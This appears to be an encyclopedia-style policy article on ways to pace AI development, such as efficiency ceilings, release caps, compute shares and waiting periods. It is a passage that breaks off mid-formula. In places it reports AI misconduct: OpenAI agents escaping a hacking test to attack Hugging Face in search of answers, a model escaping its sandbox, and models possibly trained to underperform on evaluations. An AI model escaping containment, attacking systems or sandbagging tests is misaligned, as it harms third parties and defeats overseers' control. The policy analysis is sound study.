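# Ceilings on compute-efficiency gains and caps on model releases as ways to slow AI development

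## How AI progress is made and where it can be limited

A government could slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI) by setting a ceiling on compute-efficiency gains or a cap on model releases. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI model, and compute efficiency rises as developers need less of it to reach a given level of performance. The ceiling would limit how fast efficiency may improve, and the cap would limit how many new top-end models a developer may release in a given period. Both would limit the results of AI development rather than its inputs, such as chips. No country has made either one law, and few detailed proposals exist.

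### From chips to release

The companies that build the most capable models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, all follow roughly the same route.

AI progress starts with chips. Training a model means adjusting its weights, which are billions of internal numbers, by repeating simple arithmetic a vast number of times. Developers count this arithmetic in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A frontier model, one at or near the highest capability yet reached, now takes about 10^27 FLOP to train, according to a critic of Anthropic whom Hot Air quoted in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). A company cannot train a model without enough chips, so a rule on chips affects every later stage of development. The United States already uses export controls to restrict the sale of advanced chips to China.

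Once researchers have chips, they run experiments in which they train many small models, vary the data, architecture or learning procedure, and keep the changes that give a better model for the same compute. Many of the efficiency gains come from this work. Its pace depends on the compute available for experiments and the labour that goes into designing them and interpreting the results. AI models now supply a growing part of that labour. A regulator could restrict either the compute or the labour.

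The next stage is the large training run, which begins with pretraining, where the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of data. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens the behaviour that earned good grades. Pretraining is the most expensive and time-consuming stage (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*, 2026), and its start is a discrete event, which makes it a convenient point to apply a rule. In November 2026, Anthropic voluntarily delayed the start of its next pretraining run until January at the earliest, to strengthen the protection of its weights and improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). Pausing one stage is less effective if work continues on the stage before it. Anthropic's smaller-scale research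 went on in the meantime and will make up for some of the delay.

A developer's staff can use a new model before any customer does, and the company may never release it. This internal deployment matters more than it used to because staff now use the new model to work on code, experiments and training data for the next one. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI models build more capable successors, which then do the same. A rule on internal deployment could require a risk assessment before internal use begins, or a waiting period before a new model may work on its successor.

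The last step is release, through an app, a paid interface for programmers or, for some models, a download of the weights. The developer then starts earning revenue from customers, and competitors can start training their own models on the new model's answers, a practice called distillation. A regulator can block, delay or count releases. According to *AI*, a newsletter post on Anthropic's plans (Parekh, 2026), the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers (the filters that catch harmful requests) improve. Such a pause does not by itself stop a company from using the withheld models internally.

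### Effective compute

Two quantities explain much of the growth in what training runs achieve: how much calculation a developer buys, and how well it uses that calculation. Effective compute combines them:

E = C × A

C is physical compute, in FLOP. A is compute efficiency relative to a base year, when A equals 1. E is effective compute, the amount of compute a developer would have needed to get the same performance with the base year's methods. Suppose a certain level of performance took 10^26 FLOP in the base year and takes 10^25 now. A has risen to 10, and a run of 10^27 FLOP with today's methods counts as 10^28 FLOP of effective compute.

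Because E is a product, growth factors multiply. Take round numbers, chosen only for illustration: physical compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grows twelvefold. On a logarithmic scale the multiplication becomes addition:

log₁₀ E = log₁₀ C + log₁₀ A

The unit on this scale is the order of magnitude, a factor of ten. Fourfold growth a year is 0.60 orders of magnitude, and threefold growth is 0.48. They add up to 1.08, which is the same twelvefold growth as before.

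A ceiling of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year on efficiency gains, a factor of about 1.6, would reduce the total growth in effective compute from 1.08 to 0.80 orders of magnitude a year. Effective compute would still grow more than sixfold a year because developers would keep buying chips. If physical compute were frozen instead and efficiency left unlimited, effective compute would still triple every year. The basic argument for limiting efficiency is therefore that a limit on chips alone becomes less effective over time, as developers learn to do more with the chips they have.

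C and A are not quite as independent as they look in the formula. Experiments consume compute, so a shortage of chips also slows the search for better methods. An efficiency ceiling does not similarly reduce chip purchases. If anything, a company whose efficiency gains are capped has more reason to buy hardware.

### Limits on inputs, on research and on outputs

The possible rules along this route fall into three groups, depending on what they limit.

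An input restriction limits the chips, data centres or training compute used to develop AI. Export controls are the current example, although they restrict buyers in one country and leave American companies free to buy as many chips as they can afford.

In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, describes a research restriction, meaning a limit on how developers do their research. A company would have to devote at least a set share of its compute, perhaps 70 percent, to serving outside customers, and another 25 percent or so to safety research whose code and results it publishes. It could keep all its chips, but only about 5 percent of their capacity would remain for making models more capable. Auditors with extensive access to the company would check the shares. The company would have to publish its safety research because a regulator would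 struggle to tell it from capability research. If the company used the safety share for capability research, it would have to publish that too, so it would fund the work alone while its competitors also benefited.

An output restriction limits the results of AI development. OpenAI proposed one on 30 November 2026 in *People must remain in control of the future*. It would limit how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, and would loosen as safety techniques improve. OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, used alongside other evaluations.

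Some rules measure an output but limit something else. The AI Futures Project also wants the government to track AI capability and raise or lower the compute shares accordingly. The government could, for instance, use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. The rule would still be a research restriction, because a company would comply by changing how it uses its chips.

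"Output" can mean efficiency gains, measured capability or releases, and a law would have to specify which. Efficiency gains are increases in A. Measured capability is what a finished model can do, as judged by benchmark scores, perplexity or tests for particular dangerous skills. A release is the moment when people outside the company can first use a model.

Compute efficiency, capability and model releases often increase together, but each can change without the others. A developer that doubles its efficiency can use the gain to make a cheaper model with the same capability. Another can raise capability with no efficiency gain by buying more chips. Either can keep the resulting model in-house. A company can also release five small variants in a month without advancing the frontier.

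An efficiency ceiling alone puts no upper bound on capability, and a release cap alone puts none on either capability or efficiency. A limit on measured capability comes closest to restricting what people fear, but it depends on tests that developers have a motive to game. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might train their models to underperform on these tests, though it thinks auditors could probably detect this.

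### How pacing became a policy question

Pacing means deliberately moderating how fast frontier AI capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping them. The term gained its current prominence in July 2026 with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short open letter signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signatories reasoned that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then outpace anyone's ability to control them, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and institutional tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development.

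The letter does not ask for an immediate slowdown. As The Decoder pointed out in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, it does not call for a stop or a pause, and the signatories disagreed about what should come next. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not sprawl. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he thought a planned approach was better than a panicked one. The letter is good evidence that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but it is not evidence for any particular cap.

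The signatories held that the world lacks the tools for pacing. About a week later, the AI Futures Project was more confident, writing that the US government could require pacing of American companies with little setup time, though preparation would make it cheaper and more effective. It tentatively proposed four options: a temporary pause on capability improvements, the compute shares, a limit on which models may assist AI research, and a maximum level of risk for each company, as estimated by outside assessors. These options include neither an efficiency ceiling nor a release cap. For the economics blog Noahpinion, too, the biggest question in the debate was whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI, which concerns research methods.

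In September, Amodei went further than the letter and called for a slowdown, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being asked to. The attack grew out of an internal test of hacking skill. According to OpenAI's account in The Decoder, the models broke out to the internet and targeted Hugging Face because they had concluded that it might host the test's answers. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months, a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

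He also explained why he had seen little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause. The models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones, so extra time would have helped little. He thought that researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that even one or two more years before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk. The value of pacing therefore depends as much on how developers use the extra time as on how much they get.

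His plan had three steps. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access close to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevents such agreements. The last step would be coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as possible. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly agreed that frontier AI development needs to be paced, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. President Trump was sceptical.

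On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into an outline for legislation with five principles:

1. Developers assess the risks of a frontier model before they train it or use it internally, as well as before release.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test frontier models, and the government can block training, internal use or release.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
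4. A waiting period keeps a significantly more capable model from improving its successors straight away.
5. The law paces the frontier as a whole.

The fifth principle bears most directly on output caps. Amodei wants legislation to moderate "the rate at which AI capabilities advance across the industry", as quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). UA.News describes two ways to do this. The law could limit the compute companies use to expand capabilities, or it could forbid them to train or deploy models above a certain capability level without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers the second and would let a regulatory agency set the thresholds. Parekh also describes the principle as a set of capability thresholds. Hot Air, whose article is hostile to the whole plan, reports the same preference and adds that the agency could block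 models that pose no imminent risk. None of these accounts mentions a ceiling on efficiency gains or a cap on the number of releases.

Amodei's preferred version is still an output restriction, one on measured capability. It acts as a gate that a company may pass as soon as it can show adequate safeguards, so the industry's pace depends on how long the safety work takes. OpenAI's proposal from the same day has a similar gate at each successive threshold. An efficiency ceiling or a release cap would hold every developer to a fixed rate, even one with fully adequate safeguards. It would be less targeted, but nobody would have to judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

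Critics attacked the November plan from both sides. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do so. Hot Air objected that the law would bind only American companies, while Chinese developers release strong new models nearly every month. Stanton reports that Amodei's answer is to combine domestic rules with tighter export controls and better protection against theft and distillation. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to distil from and less advanced algorithms to steal. The size of that effect depends on how much of China's progress comes from American models and algorithms.

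## Choosing between limits on inputs, research and outputs

Before a government can decide how strict a limit should be, it has to choose whether to limit chips, research compute, efficiency gains, test scores or releases. Developers will adapt to whichever quantity it limits. Some of these quantities are easy to count but only loosely related to danger, while others are closely related to danger but hard to count.

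### Four tests for a limit

A designer can put four questions to any candidate:

1. Can someone outside the company measure it?
2. How closely does it track the risk?
3. Can the developer control it in advance, so that it knows before starting a piece of work whether the result will be legal?
4. What happens to the chips, staff and money that the limit frees?

The quantities closest to the risk tend to be the hardest to measure. The AI Futures Project regards the other quantities as proxies for risk and would ideally limit risk itself, for example by requiring each company to stay below a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. Outside assessors would have to estimate that chance, and companies would press them for low estimates. A government could also use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, and nobody could prove that the assessors were biased. Limits on compute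 are easier to check because inspectors can count compute.

Advance control matters because developers can plan for a limit on spending far more easily than for one on discoveries. A law that penalises results nobody could foresee will either punish developers for bad luck or push them to stay well below the limit.

A company barred from using its chips for a bigger model will use them for something else, which could be serving customers, doing safety research, or preparing for when the limit ends.

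*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, uses a different list of criteria. Under this list, a pacing measure should target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, leave the spread of existing AI alone, and do little harm if the danger never appears. It should also not put cautious developers and countries at a disadvantage or create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. These criteria mostly concern side effects. A measure could meet all five without slowing AI development, so a designer needs both lists.

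### Limits on chips and training compute

Compute is easier to measure than research or outputs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes the physical reasons. Outsiders can detect large-scale training because it often needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. Compute is also excludable, meaning that a government can deny someone access to it, because a chip can be in only one place at a time. Algorithms and trained models are harder to withhold because anyone who copies one has it permanently. Compute is quantifiable because chips have known speeds and operators can log how long they run. A small number of companies also dominate chip design, chip fabrication and the production of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, so a government has few suppliers to monitor.

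Developers can also set the size of a training run in advance, and they can stop a run at short notice. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it during testing. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, for two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning on models it meant to deploy, and it kept its largest planned run on hold.

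Compute tracks the risk less well. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a system's abilities increasingly depend on its scaffolding (the software that connects models to tools and to each other) and on the compute spent running it, neither of which is included in a count of training FLOP. A fixed threshold also goes out of date. The compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 3 a year, according to an estimate cited by Barnett (2025) in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. At that rate, a law capping training runs at 10^26 FLOP would, after three years, allow models that would have needed 27 times as much compute when it passed. Anthropic's June 2026 framework for regulating frontier AI starts from a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, combined with tests of a company's revenue or research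 spending, but would eventually switch to capability thresholds, as The Decoder reported in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

A compute cap would stay effective for longer if it also slowed the search for efficient methods. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to find out how much compute that search needs. Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two strong open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in their direct predecessors. For each innovation, Barnett added up the FLOP of the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it and noted the speed of the hardware.

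Many of the totals are tiny by current standards. The experiments behind the transformer, the architecture that most language models still use, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no FLOP because they compute a mathematically identical result faster. Some of these nine still need a lot of hardware to test. ZeRO, which spreads a training run across many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 Nvidia H100s.

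Barnett then calculated how many of the innovations would have exceeded a given cap. A limit equal to the compute that trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have blocked only about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100s, which is one server's worth. Yet either limit would shut down the AI industry as it now exists.

The estimate could be too high or too low. Published papers leave out failed experiments, and often the later work that confirms a method at full scale, so the research used more compute than Barnett could count. But researchers under a cap would run smaller experiments and abandon weak ideas sooner. Barnett also counts every innovation equally, although the blocked half may have produced much more or much less than half of the efficiency gains.

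A more serious gap is that the sample covers only the pretraining of open models. Calero (2026), in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, argues that some discoveries require large models. Training a model to reason would not have worked at the scale of GPT-2, however much compute researchers had spent looking for the method. A cap on training runs would delay such discoveries.

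Compute caps may also become more effective over time. In Barnett's data, the FLOP used to develop each innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year and the hardware about 2.1-fold, both faster than chips became cheaper. If those trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would require about 10^24 FLOP or 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level might slow algorithmic progress. Such a cap would still be 10 to 100 times lower than the compute developers used to train frontier models in 2025. Barnett concludes that caps need to be combined with other rules, such as legal restrictions, and warns against taking the result as proof that algorithmic progress can't be managed.

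The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million hours on the superior H100 and performed no better. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) treats the comparison as evidence that algorithms could keep improving even if compute stopped growing. Some observers doubt DeepSeek's figures. DeepSeek's chief executive said that money was not a problem for the company but the bans on advanced chips were, so the export controls evidently hindered DeepSeek, though they did not stop it from finding better methods.

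A moratorium on new data centres would reduce the supply of compute for everyone, without freeing any chips for other work. Calero objects that it would restrict ordinary use of AI as much as research, along with specialised scientific systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. A cap on individual training runs does free chips, but a company can move them straight into experiments. Calero estimates that final training runs use only about 10 percent of research and development compute, though that figure rests largely on one estimate for one company in one year. If it is roughly right, a cap on training runs leaves most of the search for better methods unaffected.

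### Limits on research compute

Two proposals therefore apply to research compute as a whole. They also fit Ball and Ramakrishnan's preference for regulating the companies that build the most powerful models rather than the models themselves.

The AI Futures Project proposes reserving 70 percent of a company's compute for outside customers, 25 percent for published safety research and 5 percent for capabilities. A company could get around this split by having an outside firm use the customer share to generate training data and then buying that data, or by training on records of its customers' conversations. Under the proposal, companies would agree to do neither.

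The publication rule may also make safety research less informative. A company that has to publish the code of its safety experiments will be reluctant to run them on its best production code, and experiments on other code may reveal less about the models that matter. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a safety share of only 5 percent, low enough that little would be lost if the company used all of it for capabilities. It would allow pre-approved exceptions to publication, for instance for code that reveals a model's architecture, and raise the share towards 25 percent once the arrangement produced safety results without much capability progress. It still expects some of the safety share to benefit capabilities. It assumes in its modelling that this benefit equals that of another 5 percent of compute, so the effective capability share is nearer 10 percent.

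Calero prefers an absolute limit to a share and proposes three layers. A hard cap would limit the total compute that a company may use for research and development in a year. Below the cap, a progressive tax would make each additional unit of research compute more expensive, starting at a level of use high enough to spare small companies. A separate cap on single training runs would prevent a company from putting its whole research allowance into one enormous model. A company could earn a higher cap by presenting an approved safety case, a documented argument that it can handle faster progress.

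A limit set as a share of a company's compute allows more research compute as the company grows. If total compute increases fourfold a year, 5 percent of it will equal 20 percent of today's total after one year and 80 percent after two. A regulator would have to keep lowering the share to hold research compute constant, whereas Calero's absolute cap stays the same until someone raises it.

Either limit is harder to measure than a chip count because inspectors have to know what the chips are doing. As a rough check, Calero suggests subtracting the compute that serves customers from the total the company owns. A dishonest company could label research compute as serving customers, but it would struggle to disguise a very large training run that way, which is another reason for the backstop. Even an honest company could find some work hard to classify, such as generating synthetic training data.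 Calero would count any compute the company controls whose output benefits its research. Companies might also split into several legal entities to multiply their allowances, so the law would have to combine the compute of related entities.

Limiting research compute targets the risk more directly than limiting training compute because research compute covers the search for better methods, but it is still a blunt measure. The AI Futures Project concedes that capping research compute at a constant share gains most of the extra time at relatively low capability levels, when time is worth less. Later, the danger is greater and more capable models could do more of the safety work. Another weakness, Calero notes, is that a company-level cap binds only the leaders and lets followers catch up, partly by using methods the leaders publish.

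### Limits on which models may do the research

A government could restrict the AI models that assist researchers instead of limiting research compute. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to conduct or assist AI research. Auditors would have to inspect what each model does and decide whether it counts as AI research, which the group thinks is feasible after some trial and error. It would like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety work, but only if companies could not exploit the exemptions.

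The rule has some advantages over a compute limit. A newly trained model gets no early chance to sabotage research or shape its successor to its own ends. Customers would probably also get a new model before the company's own researchers, which reverses the current order and gives society more time to react.

Amodei's waiting period is a shorter version of the same rule. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a much more capable model could not be used to develop later frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei proposes a delay because he sees AI assistance in AI development as a continuum. Companies have used models for years to write data-filtering code and speed up calculations on their chips, and full recursive self-improvement is at the far end. With a waiting period, the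 regulator does not have to decide how much automation is too much, but someone still has to separate capability work from safety work.

How much time such a rule gains depends on how much the new model would have helped. If W is the length of the wait, s₀ the speed of research with the older models and s₁ the speed with the new one, the delay D is

D = W × (1 − s₀ / s₁)

A 90-day wait sets the company back 45 days if the new model would double the speed of research, but only about 8 days if it would add 10 percent. The rule therefore has the most effect when AI is dramatically speeding up its own development. The AI Futures Project hopes that people who doubt such an acceleration will accept the rule because they would expect it to change little.

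Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models. By the same formula, this gains at most a week if a new model doubles research speed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The real gain is probably less than a week, because that figure measures AI help as a whole and the wait removes only the newest model.

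The writer Olle Häggström considers the offer close to worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he assumes that there will be six more generations of models before AI that Anthropic can no longer stop. Six waits of 14 days add up to a delay of 84 days, even on the generous assumption that no progress happens during the waits. If each generation would have doubled research speed, the delay is only 42 days.

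Häggström's arithmetic gives a much longer delay for the law that Amodei proposes. Six waits of 60 to 90 days come to between 360 and 540 days, or half that with the same doubling. He objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors have to as well. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance of delay unconditionally. Amodei's position makes more sense if a lead is worth keeping. Parekh reports him saying that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waited 90 days alone could therefore lose its place with every generation.

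Others doubt that outsiders can tell whether Anthropic is keeping its word. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, makes this point about the 14-day wait and the postponement of Anthropic's next pretraining run by at least six weeks. Nobody outside the company saw the original start date, and Anthropic itself decides what counts as capability work, which has to wait, and what counts as safety work, which does not. The post accepts that the company did delay something, because its stock market prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and a false statement there would carry legal risk. METR's assessors could in principle check these claims from inside the company. The postponement had some visible use, since Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring and says that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

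### The case for starting small

Amodei presents the 14-day wait as a first step that Anthropic may lengthen, and argues that even a short wait prevents a new model from starting work on its successor immediately. A better argument for starting small is that nobody has run any of these schemes before.

The AI Futures Project recommends that companies and the government pilot its proposals now, especially a safety-compute share of 5 to 20 percent, because the details of the publication rule need working out in practice. Its members disagree about whether aggressive pacing today would do much good, but all of them support a moderate pilot. A government that waits for the critical moment may change its mind before then or recognise the moment too late. Starting early also sets a precedent and trains the people who will have to run the stricter version.

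Calero sees the political appeal of a weak limit that a government can tighten as evidence comes in, but also the danger that once officials have the power to slow AI development, they may use it when another tool would work better.

These arguments justify a small first step only if someone has the authority and evidence to expand it. Amodei's legal version would give an agency that authority, while Anthropic's voluntary version depends on the company, which describes it as an experiment.

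### Limits on outputs

Limits on chips or research compute slow progress indirectly, so their designers have to guess how much progress a given restriction will prevent. A limit on outputs specifies the permitted result directly. But the three kinds of output differ so much on the four tests that it makes little sense to accept or reject limits on all of them together.

Releases are the easiest to measure because they happen in public, although a law would have to define which ones count. An assessor has to infer compute efficiency by comparing how much compute different training runs needed to reach the same performance.

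A limit on measured capability falls between a ceiling on efficiency gains and a cap on releases. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published scores for the company's models, from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent ones. The scores are logarithms of perplexity, and lower scores mean better prediction. Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

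Perplexity is not ready to serve as the metric for such a limit. Developers use different training and test data, and step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity, which OpenAI acknowledges, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). OpenAI's scores come from its private code, so outsiders cannot verify them, according to *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that comparable scores from other companies are not available.

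The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a more damaging observation in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores despite being almost three years apart, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training done after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models. A perplexity limit just beyond GPT-4's score would have permitted nearly all of that progress. Mowshowitz still finds the measure useful. He quotes a METR employee who, speaking personally, thinks it is a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because efficiency gains account for a large part of the current acceleration.

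Measured capability tracks the risk most closely, but even a good score does not reveal which abilities a model will have. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.7. The Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* that OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. Compute efficiency matters because, as Barnett points out, governments may no longer be able to monitor all the relevant compute if dangerous capabilities need less and less of it. A cap on releases addresses the danger from outside users but not what happens inside the company. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July were unreleased, as Fist and Khan note, so a release cap would not have prevented the attack.

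The main weakness of output limits is that developers have little advance control over results, which they learn only after doing the work. Releases are the exception, because the developer chooses their date. A developer can watch perplexity fall during a training run and stop at an agreed score, but it learns what the model can do only by testing it afterwards. Efficiency gains are even harder to control. Researchers cannot schedule a discovery, arrange for it to save exactly 40 percent of the compute, or forget it afterwards, but the company can control whether it uses the discovery in its next large model.

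Calero's comparison of caps and taxes on compute helps with this problem. A cap makes the quantity of compute certain but leaves the cost to industry uncertain, while a tax does the opposite. Calero therefore favours caps where harm jumps suddenly past some level, as it might with loss of control over AI, and taxes where harm rises smoothly, as with many effects on society. A tax lets the most valuable work continue and raises money for reducing risks. As companies become willing to pay more, a tax restrains them less, which relieves pressure but also slows AI development less. A tax also works badly if the riskiest work is what companies would pay most for, which could well be true of AI that improves AI.

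Another reason to tax outputs rather than cap them is that developers can overshoot unexpectedly. Under a cap, a developer would then have broken the law through a result it could not foresee, whereas under a tax it would only owe money. Calero's layered design can also be used for outputs. A charge that rises as a company approaches the ceiling would absorb small surprises, and a hard stop above it would guard against large ones. The hard stop could apply to the use of a model or method, which the company does control.

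Of the three kinds of limit, output limits do the least to move a company's chips and researchers to other work. A company under an efficiency ceiling can buy more hardware and save new methods for later, while one under a release cap can keep improving models for internal use. Both responses build up an overhang, meaning progress that the company can use all at once when the limit ends. Fist and Khan argue that pacing should include incentives to move resources into spreading existing AI and into safety research. An output limit creates no such incentive unless it lifts when safeguards are adequate, as Amodei's capability thresholds would. An efficiency ceiling or a release cap would need to be paired with another rule that redirects resources, and the AI Futures Project's compute shares are the most developed candidate.

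| What the law limits | Can outsiders measure it? | Does it track the risk? | Can the developer control it in advance? | Where does freed capacity go? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips or training compute | Yes, by counting | Loosely, and less each year | Yes | Into experiments, if only training runs have a cap |
| Research compute | Yes, with auditors inside | Moderately | Yes | To customers, and to safety research if the law requires it |
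| Age of the models that assist research | Yes, if auditors can classify the work | Well, if AI drives the acceleration | Yes | New models serve customers and safety work first |
| Compute efficiency | Only by inference | Partly | Poorly; only the use of new methods | Into more chips and stored-up methods |
| Measured capability | Partly; no common yardstick yet | Most closely | Partly | Into safeguards, if these open the gate |
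| Releases | Yes, once the law defines them | Weakly; misses internal use | Yes | Into internal use |

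## Measuring how fast compute efficiency improves

An efficiency ceiling needs a number, such as a doubling each year, and the regulator needs a way to tell whether a developer has exceeded it. Published estimates of how fast efficiency grows vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year, and a controlled experiment published a month later found less than 1.6. Some of the variation is statistical noise, and much of the rest arises because researchers use one name for several quantities.

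### Comparing compute at a fixed level of performance

The usual method starts from a fixed level of performance, such as a score on a set of tests. The researcher finds the least compute that any model needed to reach that level at an earlier date, finds the same figure for a later date, and divides the first by the second. The annual rate is then

g = (F₁ / F₂)^(1/t)

F₁ and F₂ are the two amounts of training compute in FLOP, t is the time between them in years, and g is the factor by which efficiency grew each year.

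*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies this to two models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. F₁/F₂ is therefore 10 and t is 0.625, so g is 10^1.6, or about 40 times a year. The newer model reasons at length before it answers, which makes it more expensive to run than the older, much larger one. But the two base models, which lack the extra training for reasoning, are about equally capable, so reasoning does not account for all of the gain.

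Comparing another pair of models gives a very different rate. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 had five years earlier, but did much better on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the scores of other GPT models to estimate how much compute the older methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b. By this estimate, compute efficiency improved by a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

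Estimating the rate of improvement from two models released close together can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would multiply efficiency by about 244 million in a year. Researchers therefore use many models. Some draw a line through the models that used the least compute at each performance level, and others fit a statistical model that relates performance to compute and date.

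### Estimates up to 2024

The first estimates were for image classifiers. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained well-known open models and found that matching AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019, which means efficiency grew by a factor of 1.7 a year. In 2022 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a statistical model and found that the compute requirement halved every 9 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. If the requirement halves every h months, efficiency grows by a factor of 2^(12/h) a year, so their estimate is a factor of 2.5 a year, with a range of 1.4 to 8.

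Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did the same for text. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known size, training data and perplexity on standard texts, and fitted a formula in which each year of progress has the same effect as a fixed percentage increase in model size and data. The compute needed for a given perplexity halved about every 8 months, so efficiency improved 2.8 times a year. The commonly quoted factor of 3 comes from this estimate. Ho and colleagues first gave an interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, then widened it in the published version to 2 to 22 months, or roughly 1.5 to 64 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives the narrower range of 2 to 6 times a year, citing a 2024 study.

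The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers with better methods may need less data to compete. Large datasets then tend to go with poor methods, so the fit underestimates how much extra data helps and attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time. The exponent for the effect of data is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, but the 2024 study found about 0.04. As a first approximation, Whitfill suggests that the study overstated progress about ninefold.

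The ninefold error would apply to the growth exponent, so growth of 2.8 times a year would become about 1.1 times a year. Whitfill stresses that the two exponents could differ for other reasons, and that the bias could also run in the opposite direction if the developers with the most data have the best methods. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45 percent a year was measured as 16.5 percent or 93 percent, depending on the direction of the bias.

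### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Perplexity on old texts no longer captures what people want from a model, but newer tests have the opposite problem: models often go from failing a benchmark to mastering it within a year or two, so no single test gives a long series. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this by combining many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe how it works. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

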